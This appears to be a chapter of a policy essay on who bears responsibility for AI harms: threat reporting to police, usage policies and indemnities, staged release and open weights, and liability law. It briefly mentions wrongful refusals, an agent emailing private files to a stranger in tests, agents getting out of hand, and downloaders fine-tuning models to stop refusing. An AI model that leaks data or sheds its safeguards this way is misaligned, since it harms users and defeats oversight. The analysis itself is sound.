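| Reported, low threshold | 72 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 15 |
| Reported, high threshold | 36 | about 100 | about 1 in 4 |

Even with the high threshold, most reports are mistaken. The low threshold adds reports on 36 planners and 900 harmless people, or 25 harmless people for each planner. The number of mistaken reports for each killing prevented is higher still, because some planners would have changed their minds and the police will fail to stop others. If half of the 36 would have killed someone, and the police stop half of those, the extra reports prevent nine killings, or one for every 100 mistaken reports.

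Making a hundred mistaken reports to save one life might be reasonable if each report leads to a phone call from a tactful officer. It might not be if armed police break down the door, since they could kill somebody by mistake. A developer therefore cannot set a sensible threshold for reporting users without knowing what the police do with its reports. It should also tell the police how uncertain it is and whether the user said he was writing fiction. The police can often find out things the developer cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun.

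OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown of the referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how many were mistaken. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be much more useful if it included what the police found.

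At least one referral led to a conviction. In *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 박 (2026) describes a 25-year-old in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but he had a named victim, a place and a date, so reporting him was an easy decision. Van Rootselaar's case was apparently less clear.

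A legislature could require developers to report threats instead of leaving the decision to them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, favours such a law because, he told Bond, the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. But a company that could be penalised for failing to report a threat, and not for a mistaken report, would probably report far too many people. A good law would have to specify how serious and how credible a threat must be before a company has to report it, and a regulator would need to check for both missed threats and mistaken reports.

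### Staff who disagree with their superiors

If the plaintiffs are right about what happened inside OpenAI, some staff thought the company should call the police and their superiors disagreed. Daniel Bibb, the Manhattan prosecutor whose conduct Simon and Wendel disagree about, was in a similar position. After investigating his case for two years, he decided that the defendants were innocent, but his superiors told him to go ahead. He said afterwards that he "threw" the case. According to Simon, he appears only to have shared strategic information with the defence and refrained from attacking witnesses he thought truthful.

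Luban praised Bibb. Wendel objected that Bibb's superiors had the public authority to decide, had concluded there was good reason to think the defendants guilty, and had presumably considered all the evidence Bibb had. In Wendel's view, Bibb showed "disrespect for the legal system" by acting on his own opinion.

Simon agrees with Wendel that a lawyer should not routinely act on her own view of a case. Both also accept that how much Bibb owed his superiors depended partly on whether they had decided in good faith and with the relevant information. But Bibb said they had not acted in good faith, and his remarks suggest that they preferred to leave the decision to a judge or jury rather than take responsibility for ending the case. Simon complains that Wendel simply assumed the superiors were telling the truth.

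The American Bar Association's Rule 5.2 for junior lawyers fits this disagreement quite well. A junior lawyer may follow her supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. If the answer is clearly wrong, she is responsible for what she does even though she was following orders.

By that standard, a reviewer at OpenAI who deferred to her superiors did nothing wrong if they had read the conversations and honestly judged that the threat did not warrant a report. People can reasonably disagree about whether a teenager's violent messages amount to a plan. If her superiors had instead refused to report the threat because doing so might embarrass the company, she would have had no good reason to defer. OpenAI denies that anything like this happened.

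Should a reviewer who is overruled call the police herself? Unlike Bibb, who worked secretly against his own office, she could act openly, and the police would investigate before doing anything to the user. On the other hand, she can read private conversations only because she has promised to follow the company's rules. If each reviewer could decide for herself when to call the police, the most anxious one would in effect set the threshold for everyone.

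A staff member who learns of a danger should normally take it to someone more senior who isn't responsible for the company's reputation, and ask for written reasons. If she still believes that somebody is about to die and nobody will listen, she should call. Rule 1.6 gives individual lawyers the same permission, with or without their firm's consent.

### How developers see their own responsibility

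A reviewer can only object if she thinks the danger is her business, and interview studies suggest that many people who build AI are unsure whether it is theirs. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. One thought the debate about AI ethics hardly affected most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others". Another tried to avoid the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently. The one who worked on medical AI said that strict regulation had already settled such questions, so staff thought about them even less.

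For *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners accepted some responsibility but assigned much of it to others, including the powerful organisations that set the terms of their work and the users who decided what to do with the product. They were partly right, since an engineer often can't overrule her manager or supervise a customer. But assigning responsibility to others becomes an excuse when the manager says the engineers would have spoken up if anything were wrong.

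When many people contribute to a result, each can point to someone else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) reviews several studies in which developers discuss their moral agency. It concludes that they feel responsible for more than their role requires, but lack a strong professional community to discuss hard choices with and often work in places where acting on their conscience is difficult.

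These studies are small, and the six interviews from 2019 took place before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. They provide little evidence about people whose whole job is to read threats. But lacking a professional community would be a serious problem for those people. A lawyer who is unsure whether to reveal a client's plan may consult another lawyer about her own duties, and Rule 1.6 lets her disclose what is necessary to get that advice. A reviewer at an AI company who disagrees with her manager about a teenager's messages may have nobody outside the company she is allowed to ask.

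## How usage policies and staged release divide responsibility

OpenAI noticed Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account because it broke the company's usage policy, the contractual rules on what people may do with its models. The other large developers have similar policies, and deployers also sign contracts about who pays when something goes wrong. These documents help show which decisions developers have kept for themselves and which they have left to others. They are poor evidence of what developers morally owe, because company lawyers write them to protect the company.

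### What the developers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends anything to its Claude models, including the customers of companies that have built Claude into their products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which monitors changes to companies' terms. The man who wrote the fake bank letters would have broken at least two of its rules, which forbid phishing and impersonating an organisation to mislead people.

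Anthropic also forbids using Claude for some things that are lawful in many places, such as designing a conventional weapon, holding an erotic chat or tracking somebody's movements without their consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid lobbying, political campaigning and real-money gambling, among other uses. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter but still forbids pornography and insults.

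A developer with a list like this cannot claim the neutrality about lawful uses that the standard conception expects of lawyers. It has considered what its customers might lawfully do and refused to help with some of it, as ordinary morality would have it do.

Pepper would worry about a few companies all refusing the same things. The three lists overlap on fraud, malicious software and monitoring people without their consent, but they differ on several controversial subjects. OpenAI's list does not mention erotica for adults, and Anthropic objects to political messages mainly when they deceive or intimidate people. If one developer turns away a campaign manager or a writer of erotic fiction, another may accept them, so the fear of an oligarchy is less pressing for those uses.

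The developers permit some other uses only if a person checks the model's work. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review recommendations to individuals about matters such as housing, credit, medicine and law, and that person must be free to change them. Anyone who receives a recommendation, or is the subject of a decision based on one, must be told that AI produced the recommendation.

Suppose the teacher's landlord asks the letter-writing assistant whether he should evict her. Anthropic counts a recommendation to begin an eviction as high-risk, so a qualified person would have to review the answer, and if the landlord acted on it, he would have to tell the teacher that AI was involved. If he has already decided to evict her and only wants help writing the notice, he may avoid both requirements, because Anthropic exempts help with carrying out a decision a person has already made.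 But Anthropic also counts preparing a legal document for somebody to sign as high-risk, so it is unclear which clause would govern the notice.

Under the same rule, a company that offers tenants an assistant may let it explain eviction law in general, but a qualified person must review its answer before it tells the teacher whether her notice is valid. OpenAI has a similar rule for tools that give other people advice requiring a licence. These rules protect her from bad advice. They also remove some of the cheap access to law that gave developers their best claim to Pepper's argument, since a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may not be able to afford an assistant whose answers a lawyer reviews.

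OpenAI reminds its users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". This is close to the opposite of nonaccountability, because it means a user can follow every rule and still act wrongly. A company that takes this view of its users would have trouble claiming that fulfilling the duties of its own role leaves it with nothing to answer for.

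### What deployers promise and who pays

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes a deployer responsible for all activity under its account. The deployer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, warn its users to check facts before relying on them, and answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the model.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement went a little further and made the deployer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the interface that connects other companies' software to Google's models, make a deployer responsible for its own use of the outputs and for use by anyone it shares them with.

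The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay if an outsider sues the other party.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses it forbids | Weapons design, erotic chats | Lobbying, gambling for money | Pornography, insults |
| Where a person must check | High-risk advice and decisions about individuals | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Automated decisions that damage someone's rights |
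| What the deployer answers for | All activity under its account | Its users' activity and all use of outputs (2025 agreement) | Use of outputs by itself and anyone it shares them with |
| Who pays if an outsider sues | Anthropic for copyright and similar claims, the deployer for breaches of the usage policy | OpenAI for copyright and similar claims, the deployer for breaches and for its own application (2025 agreement) | Google Cloud for copyright and similar claims on listed services |
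| What it can do about misuse | Warn, slow down, suspend or cut off | Withhold access, with a right of appeal | Scan for misuse, and review applications with looser safety settings |
| Exceptions | Approved security and life-science users, some governments | Approved partners, case by case | Education, science, art, or a large public benefit |

Suppose the developer in the fraud case uses terms like Anthropic's, and the letter-writing company paid it $3,000 last year. If the teacher sues the developer for her $40,000, the letter-writing company has to pay for the developer's defence and any damages, because its user broke the usage policy. The terms limit each side's liability to a year's fees, but the limit does not apply to indemnities like this one, so this small company could owe the full $40,000 plus legal fees. If a mistake by the model instead cost the company $40,000 in lost business,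 the company would probably recover nothing, because the terms exclude lost business.

The teacher never signed this contract, so it doesn't stop her from suing the developer. If the letter-writing company went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay her itself. An indemnity also changes only who pays, so a developer that had ignored warnings about fake bank letters would be just as much to blame if somebody else paid the damages. Anthropic's terms partly allow for this. Anthropic loses its indemnity where the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement, though the terms don't list ordinary carelessness.

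Developers accept responsibility more readily for copyright. Anthropic will defend a deployer against claims about the data used to train Anthropic's models. OpenAI offers similar protection for outputs, but a deployer who switches off or ignores the relevant safety features loses it under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). Google Cloud assumes that customers seeking its protection are following "responsible AI practices".

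These promises make sense on the graded view, though no doubt they also help to sell the product. A deployer cannot check what a developer trained its model on, so the developer pays. If the deployer turns off a filter, it takes the risk back. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to pay if it knew that its model readily wrote fake bank warnings, kept quiet about it, and somebody lost money. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement includes such a promise.

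The contracts fit the graded view least well when a model works as an agent. Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does, for deciding whether it suits the task, and for supervising it. OpenAI likewise makes users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. But people use agents so that they don't have to watch every step, and they didn't train the model. A user should answer for giving an agent his bank password, and for approving a payment without reading it. The case for holding him alone responsible is much weaker if the agent emails his private files to a stranger and the developer had seen it do the same thing in tests.

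### What a ban accepts and what it passes on

When a developer bans phishing, it takes on the job of judging what people do with its model, so it can no longer say that its customers' purposes are none of its business. The ban also makes a fraudster who uses the model for phishing answerable for breaking a promise to the developer, as well as for robbing his victim. Deployers also know in advance what they have to prevent.

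How much responsibility the ban passes on depends on whether users are likely to follow it. An honest company that promises not to sell its letter-writing tool to unlicensed banks will probably try to keep that promise, so the developer can reasonably rely on it. But the developer knows that a man planning to steal a pensioner's savings won't be deterred by the terms of use, so making him click "I agree" does very little to reduce its own responsibility.

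Enforcing a usage policy therefore matters more than its wording. Suppose the owner of a swimming pool puts up a sign that forbids diving at the shallow end. The sign is a fairly good defence if somebody dives in on the first day and breaks his neck. But if the owner has watched people dive there all summer without stopping them, the sign mostly proves that he knew it was dangerous. A developer that bans phishing but never looks for it is in much the same position, because the ban shows that it expected phishing.

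All three developers take steps to enforce their rules. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes software that scans for violations and a separate manual process for projects that keep behaving suspiciously. Anthropic also monitors use, and runs safeguards that can block an answer while the model is writing it. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask a deployer to suspend a user who broke the rules, and could suspend the user directly if the deployer was slow. Asking the deployer first makes sense if the deployer knows the user better, but the developer still has to notice when the deployer does nothing.

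OpenAI used to do more checking before applications launched. According to the change log of its usage policies, in October 2022 it dropped a rule requiring deployers to get approval before launching an application. The next month it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. Prior approval would have been hard to continue once very large numbers of people were building on the models, and it would have delayed many harmless products. But by ending registration, OpenAI gave up information about its deployers that it had chosen to collect, so it had more reason to monitor them well.

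OpenAI has recently gone back to prior approval for one kind of customer. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) requires companies to get permission before they give other people direct access to its models. The rule does not apply to a company that only uses a model inside its own product. Illegal resellers, like those the National Cyber Security Centre found supplying attackers, will not ask for permission. But OpenAI can now cut off any unapproved reseller it finds without showing that the reseller's customers have done harm.

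Another of the November rules serves both safety and OpenAI's business interests. It forbids customers to use the outputs of OpenAI's models to train competing models. OpenAI explains that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, but the rule covers only alternatives to OpenAI's own models and services, so it doesn't prohibit training a dangerous model that wouldn't compete with them. Anthropic and Google also have rules against copying. A developer's stated concern for safety is easier to believe when the rule would reduce its own business.

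A ban on misuse is least effective when the developer has published the model's weights. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a family of downloadable models for building medical software. It forbids people to use these models, or any model derived from them, for illegal or malicious activity, or to let others do so. A hospital's software team can learn from the policy what is acceptable, and Google might sue someone who broke it. But the policy will not restrain anyone willing to ignore it, so Google has to rely mainly on the precautions it took before publication.

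### When users lie to the model

The man who robbed the teacher told the assistant that his job was writing to a bank's customers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have considered who is responsible when someone lies to a model to get its help.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic says that deployers who accept its usage policy take on responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms, and that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

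OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, includes the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wanted the model to answer, because the model should assume that people mean well unless there is some sign that they don't. If the questioner was really a thief, OpenAI regarded this as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour, and warned that he could lose his account. The Model Spec also lets deployers adjust how a model behaves, within limits that OpenAI sets. A deployer that tells the model to trust everyone who claims to work for a bank is therefore responsible for that decision.

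Both companies are right about a single conversation. If a shopkeeper sells rat poison to a woman who says she has rats, and she puts it in her husband's soup, we blame her and not the shopkeeper. The developer's position is different because its model answers the same question thousands of times. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should therefore imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. A few requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

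Suppose 1,000 people tell the model they work for a bank and ask it to write a security warning, and 990 of them are telling the truth. The ten fraudsters are to blame for lying and for what they do with the warnings. But a developer that lets the model answer all 1,000 has accepted helping ten fraudsters in order to help 990 honest people, and it should be able to defend that choice.

The developer could defend the choice much better if it had made the answer less useful to the ten. For example, the model could write warnings that contain no link and tell customers to ring the number on the back of their card. Real banks would lose almost nothing, and the fraudster's letter would send the teacher to her actual bank. He could still write a different ending himself, but if he asked the model for one, the developer's software could flag the request as suspicious.

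A liar is to blame for deceiving the teacher, but the developer is still responsible for a policy it knew liars would exploit. Anthropic's phrase "at least part" allows for both kinds of responsibility. A developer that treated every false statement as a complete excuse would have an incentive to build models that believe whatever people tell them.

### From internal use to open weights

A usage policy applies once people have access to a model. Before that, the developer must decide who gets access, and that decision affects how much the developer can do later.

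| Release | Who can use the model | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Nearly complete, unless somebody steals the model or an agent gets out of hand |
| Selected organisations | Customers it has checked | It can monitor, change or end each customer's access |
| Its own chatbot | Anyone who signs up | It can filter answers and close accounts |
| Access through deployers | Deployers and their users | It can filter answers and cut off a deployer, but may know little about the users |
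| Open weights | Anyone | None over copies that people have already downloaded |

Staged release means moving down this table in steps, or stopping partway, to limit harm. The developer can reverse every step except the last.

Contracts can create further stages. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may try out unfinished products but may not use them commercially or pass on the products' output. Google has exempted several Gemini models from these restrictions, so customers can use those models commercially while they are still officially previews. A contractual stage limits use only to the extent that the developer insists on it.

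OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February it announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two young computer scientists had trained and published their own copy.

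Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and a nine-month delay did the public little harm. The copy raises a more interesting objection, because it suggests that a delay lasts only until somebody else catches up. But a few months can be enough to warn people or develop a way to detect fake text, so a delay is worthwhile if the developer uses the time.

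### Decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a model as capable. There was reason for caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network.

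A defender of limited duties would struggle to explain this decision, since no law required it and most of the people Anthropic turned away wanted the model for lawful work. The decision fits full responsibility, because Anthropic considered the harm that strangers might do and held back a product it could have sold. It fits graded responsibility even better, because Anthropic knew who its customers were and could withdraw the model from any of them.

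On 9 November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2, which is generally available, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Users in those two fields can also apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes.

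The arrangement resembles a pharmacy that sells weak painkillers to anyone and morphine only on prescription. A single set of safeguards would be too strict for a hospital's security team or too loose for everyone else. Having two sets reduces wrongful refusals like the one Hugging Face received during a break-in, if people apply before they need the model. It also increases Anthropic's responsibility. If a Mythos customer uses the model to attack a water company, Anthropic cannot say that the customer was one anonymous user among millions, because it examined the application and removed safeguards for that customer.

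Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. Limited-duties arguments could support a pause if the filters are so poor that releasing a model would be incompetent. Otherwise, only a company without a role-based excuse would need to pause, since a lawyer who followed the standard conception would not close her practice because some of her future clients might be crooks.

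While a release is paused, Anthropic's own staff can still use a model that its customers can't buy. This might help the company improve its filters, but it also gives Anthropic an advantage over everyone else. Amodei said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That limits the advantage only slightly. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons should also be able to explain why its own uses are safe.

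The Chinese developer Moonshot took another approach. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the data it used to train the model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and on 3 December the model led the open-weight models in a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

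The new model scored 48 points more than the old one and would have scored 57.5 points more without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If the tasks it now fails include the most dangerous ones, the precaution may have reduced the danger more than the overall score suggests. But we can't tell from the score alone, and a model that passes four-fifths of a hacking test is still very capable of hacking.

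Moonshot's method does have an important advantage for open weights. People who download a model can often train it to stop refusing, but they can't so easily add knowledge it never had. They would need to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which takes skill that most petty criminals lack but governments have. Moonshot therefore took a precaution at the last point when it had control, as the graded view requires, and accepted a lower score to do so. The timing is harder to defend, because twelve days between releasing a model and publishing its weights is very little time to learn how people misuse it.

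Whether Moonshot should have published the weights at all depends on how much they added to what attackers could already download. The jump in test scores from 33% to 81% doesn't settle that, because it compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Moonshot's own previous model rather than with other developers' models.

### Choosing who benefits

Giving a powerful model to some people and not to others may be unfair. A large bank can fill in an application and assign someone to answer the developer's questions, but a woman who maintains a small piece of free software in her spare time may not count as an organisation, even though thousands of companies rely on her code and attackers will search it for weaknesses. The developer might also favour its investors, its biggest customers or companies from its own country, and outsiders would have no way of finding out.

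The objection is stronger than Pepper's complaint about lawyers, because a client rejected by one lawyer can usually try another. Someone who is refused a security model may be worse off than before it existed, because the companies that have it will fix their own weaknesses and leave her weaknesses as the easiest to exploit.

Developers can reply that releasing a model to everyone is also a choice about who benefits. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find and repair all of them, and repairs take time to reach every computer. If everyone gets a powerful hacking model at once, attackers may well gain more from it, at the expense of people who never applied for access. Selective access can also benefit people outside the companies that receive it, because when one of them repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the new version is safer.

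This is a good reply for a short delay and a narrow range of dangerous abilities. It becomes less convincing as the months pass, because the repairs that justified the head start should be finished by then. It also doesn't show that the developer alone should choose the recipients. The developer could publish its criteria and the number of applicants it refuses, and let someone independent hear appeals. OpenAI already lets users appeal to the company when they think it has enforced its policies wrongly, and applicants denied early access have at least as good a claim to a hearing.

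The woman who maintains free software needs a simpler arrangement. A foundation that supports such projects could vouch for her, or run the model on her code and send her the results. Her users would then get the same protection as a bank's customers, and the developer would not have to give the model to everyone who claims to maintain free software.

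## How courts and liability proposals divide responsibility

A contract can settle which company pays after a successful claim against a developer, but courts and legislators decide whether a stranger like the teacher can win one. American courts have only begun to consider that question, and the proposals before legislators range from near-immunity for developers to making them pay for disasters that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

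### The legal ideas

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, such as skipping a test that any sensible developer would have run.

A product is defective if it is less safe than it should be. The fault may lie in how the manufacturer made one item (a cracked bottle), in the design of every item, or in a missing warning.

Manufacturers must also account for foreseeable misuse, the predictable ways people will use a product wrongly. A chair maker, for example, should expect customers to stand on its chairs.

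Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. If a product hurt her, she must still usually prove that it was defective. If the defendant was doing something abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, she only has to prove that the activity caused her harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, claiming among other things that the app was a defectively designed product. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because the app is software, not a tangible good.

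Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her finding that Setzer's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, Garcia could use product law to challenge the app's failure to check users' ages, but not a character's opinions.

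Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* notes that the ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and other courts may disagree with Conway. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicts that the ruling will encourage more suits. It suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits may eventually destroy the AI industry.

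The ruling would help the teacher only a little. She could argue that the model's design was defective because nothing stopped it from impersonating a bank. The developer would reply that the letter's words deceived her, and that words are expression. Both descriptions are accurate, and Conway's distinction does not determine which one should count. Her case also differs in that Setzer used the app himself, whereas a criminal used the model to deceive her.

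### Why Section 230 fits generated text badly

Section 230, an American statute from 1996, protects websites from claims over what their users post. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue him but not the forum. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, explains that the protection covers only material from "another information content provider". A provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material.

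An email service that carried the fraudster's letters to the teacher would have a good defence under this statute, because it wrote none of them. The developer's model composed the letters from a short request, so the developer looks at least partly responsible for creating them. The developer could answer that the user asked for the letters and nobody at the company chose the words. Tran thinks the user, the developer and the model all fit the statute's categories poorly. The developer would have a stronger defence if its model had only repeated a web page word for word.

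As of April 2026, according to Tran, no court case about AI-generated text had really tested Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, but OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking the statute. Tran suggests that AI companies have good reason to avoid the question, since a court might decide that a model's output is not speech, and they would then lose First Amendment protection as well. OpenAI has since taken part of that risk by relying on the First Amendment in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

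### Proposals to shield developers

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", though states could still enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

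The recommendation comes closer than any other proposal to making nonaccountability law. As Tran quotes it, it has no exception for a developer that knew what its customer was doing, though Congress could add one. In that respect it goes further than the standard conception of a lawyer's role, which never excused a lawyer who knowingly helped with a crime.

Tran's main worry is that nobody can cleanly separate a model's design from what people do with it. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A company without one breaks the law whatever its users do, so that requirement would probably survive a legal challenge. But if a state required developers to keep looking for misuse and update their safeguards, developers could argue that the state was really punishing them for their users' conduct. Tran expects states to write narrower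 laws to avoid that argument.

Illinois considered a bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its tests. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

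The shield covers only critical harms, so the teacher could still sue a careless developer over $40,000, but the victims of a billion-dollar disaster might be unable to sue the same developer for the same carelessness. A developer's carelessness matters more when the stakes are higher, though a defender could say that only the biggest claims threaten to bankrupt a developer. A defender could also say that the public gets safety reports in exchange, but a legislature can simply require those reports, as California and New York have done.

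OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology (Tolomia 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. That is an argument for a single national rule, but the rule could just as well be strict.

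The bill has stalled. On 22 May, the last of several extended deadlines, it went back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *AI Model Safety* (2026). It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it first.

### Proposals based on reasonable care

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the proposal would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

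The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, where a victim can sue whoever breaches the duty. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions. The senators may therefore mean something else by the phrase, since developers would answer to an official and victims might gain nothing. Victims might even be worse off, because the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

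*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. Nobody had published a text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 7 October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced her own framework, so the two parties had apparently not agreed by then (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

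Other members of Congress want to give victims a clearer right to sue. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The teacher is one such third party. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

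### Treating developers as manufacturers

The EU already has a law of this kind. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and the preamble in the Council of the EU's text treats AI system providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful, and no contract can limit what it owes the victim. The victim has to prove the defect, but if the technology makes that excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer must then rebut that.

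The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the teacher could not use it to recover her savings. Companies cannot claim under it.

A manufacturer owes the same compensation even if somebody else helped to cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. If a hacker uses such a flaw to get into a family's AI assistant and delete their photographs, the developer has to pay for the loss. Liability is less clear if a criminal uses a model to attack somebody else, because the model may have no such flaw. One passage of the preamble also limits foreseeable use to what results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would exclude most crime.

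The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German readers that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI from that date. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law gives effect to it, so Austrian victims may have to wait to sue under the new rules.

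The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so someone who loses her savings needs another rule that entitles her to compensation.

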